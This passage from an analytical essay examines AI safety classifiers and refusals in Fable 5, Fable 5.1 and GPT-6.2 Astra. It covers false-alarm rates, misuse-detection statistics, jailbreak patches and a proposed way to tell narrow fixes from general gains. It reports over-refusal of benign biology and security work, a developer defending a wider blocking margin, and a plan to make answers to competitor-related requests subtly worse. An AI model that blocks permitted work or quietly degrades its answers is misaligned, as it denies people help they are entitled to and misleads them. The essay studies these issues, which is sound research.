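The figures are compatible. Suppose one session in 25 concerned biology or computer security, and a safeguard triggered in each one. The overall rate would be 4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but a biologist would hardly be able to use the model for work. An average over all users doesn't show this because the false alarms are concentrated in a few professions.

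None of the three is strictly a false-alarm rate, since some of the requests may have deserved caution. A replacement answer from the weaker model can also count as help or as a refusal, depending on the scoring. Artificial Analysis counted these answers as part of Fable's score, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure.

User complaints give some idea of what the safeguards caught. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report on the launch, describes bug reports about a request to edit the résumé of an application security architect and about management software for laboratories that do no research. Both share vocabulary with subjects the safeguards cover, so resemblance is a plausible explanation. But the same article quotes a user who was switched to Opus 4.8 even when the only message was "hello!". That message doesn't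 resemble a typical harm, so something outside it, or an ordinary software fault, must have triggered the safeguard. Strange refusals are therefore not always evidence about how models categorize harm.

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI research newsletter Interconnects called the biology and computer security filters "quite sensitive" but accepted that Anthropic was consistent in using them. It objected more strongly to a third safeguard, aimed at people developing competing language models. Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that the company planned to make answers to requests related to that work subtly worse. A benchmark that counts refusals would miss harmless requests caught by mistake, since they would still get an answer.

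In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Yuan and colleagues had used "never answer virology requests" as an example of an overly conservative policy.

The next version shows the same trade-off. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's classifiers will keep blocking some benign or borderline uses, because the model is better at computer security tasks and the company wanted a wider safety margin. The classifiers cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. This over-refusal comes from the choice of threshold. A classifier may correctly rate a request as probably harmless and still block it because the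 remaining risk is too high for the developer.

A researcher testing a vaccine and a person planning an attack might send exactly the same words, and even a better classifier couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic deals with this by checking who is asking. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations with a beneficial purpose in biomedical research or computer security can apply for access to Mythos. Researchers could also send the same harmless biology questions to Fable and Mythos to measure how many refusals come from Fable's extra safeguards and how many from the model itself.

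Monitoring that doesn't block anything can tolerate more mistakes. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude after each reply whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the conversations that the classifier did not label potentially harmful.

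Even a 1% false positive rate is high when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the system would flag 78 of them. It would also flag 999 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be wrong. A reviewer can work through the flagged conversations in order of priority, but blocking every flagged user would be hard to justify.

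The same system could test whether models answer harmful requests because they fail to recognize the harm. A researcher would take conversations in which Claude had given harmful help and count how many it then flagged. A high share would mean the model could recognize the harm and had answered anyway. The 78% doesn't answer this question because it includes conversations in which Claude refused, and Claude can judge both the request and its own reply. It also comes from a comparison with another classifier, which may miss the same atypical harms.

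### Better recognition or a patched boundary

A model can have a low error rate and still use a graded category. After balanced training, the model in the earlier worked example would have made almost no errors on a benchmark of similar requests, although it still compared each request with two centres.

A developer can also lower the rates by correcting known failures one at a time. Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak (a prompting technique for getting round safeguards) that had led to US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures how well the classifier works on the technique it was made for, and is little evidence of how well it would work on the next one.

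SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biology classifiers switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported its findings, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The earlier version had also refused them when the full safeguards were on.

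The failure and the repair are hard to explain if each new model inherits a stable understanding of harm from the last. They are easier to explain if refusal is a separate habit that training can weaken or restore, which is consistent with the measurements that separate harm from refusal inside models. But a perfect score on the test that exposed the problem can't show whether OpenAI's repair was narrow or general. That would require testing the model on related requests that OpenAI had not seen.

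The OpenAI card for GPT-6.2, published on November 17, records a broader change of the same sort. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A wider boundary can compensate for poorer recognition, but it usually increases over-refusal.

OpenAI can now move this boundary for individual users as well. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts flagged as potentially high risk, so the model can reply differently to the same words from different accounts. Either a harm score with an adjustable threshold or a written policy with a separate clause for risky accounts would produce this behaviour.

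The best evidence that training did more than patch known attacks comes from tests that use unfamiliar ones. For Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI had other models write adversarial prompts, and half came from an attacker that had not been used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several messages, which OpenAI describes as quite different from those used in training. Something Astra learned must therefore have carried over to prompts with new wording.

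Comparisons with older models exaggerate the progress. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in its computer-security jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Where attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, those models were bound to do badly. The subjects were also familiar: biology, violence and computer security. New wording about a familiar harm tests whether a model depends on surface cues, but not whether it recognizes an unfamiliar harm.

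To distinguish a general improvement from a narrow patch, testers could take a failure that a developer has recently corrected and write new requests that are equally severe but progressively less like it. They would keep these requests from the developer and pair each with a harmless counterpart. If the correction was a narrow patch, refusals of the harmful requests would fall off quickly with distance from the corrected case. If the model had learned a rule that covers all the requests, it should keep refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. If it had learned a prototype of harm, refusals should decline more slowly and depend more on distance from typical harm than on distance from the corrected case.
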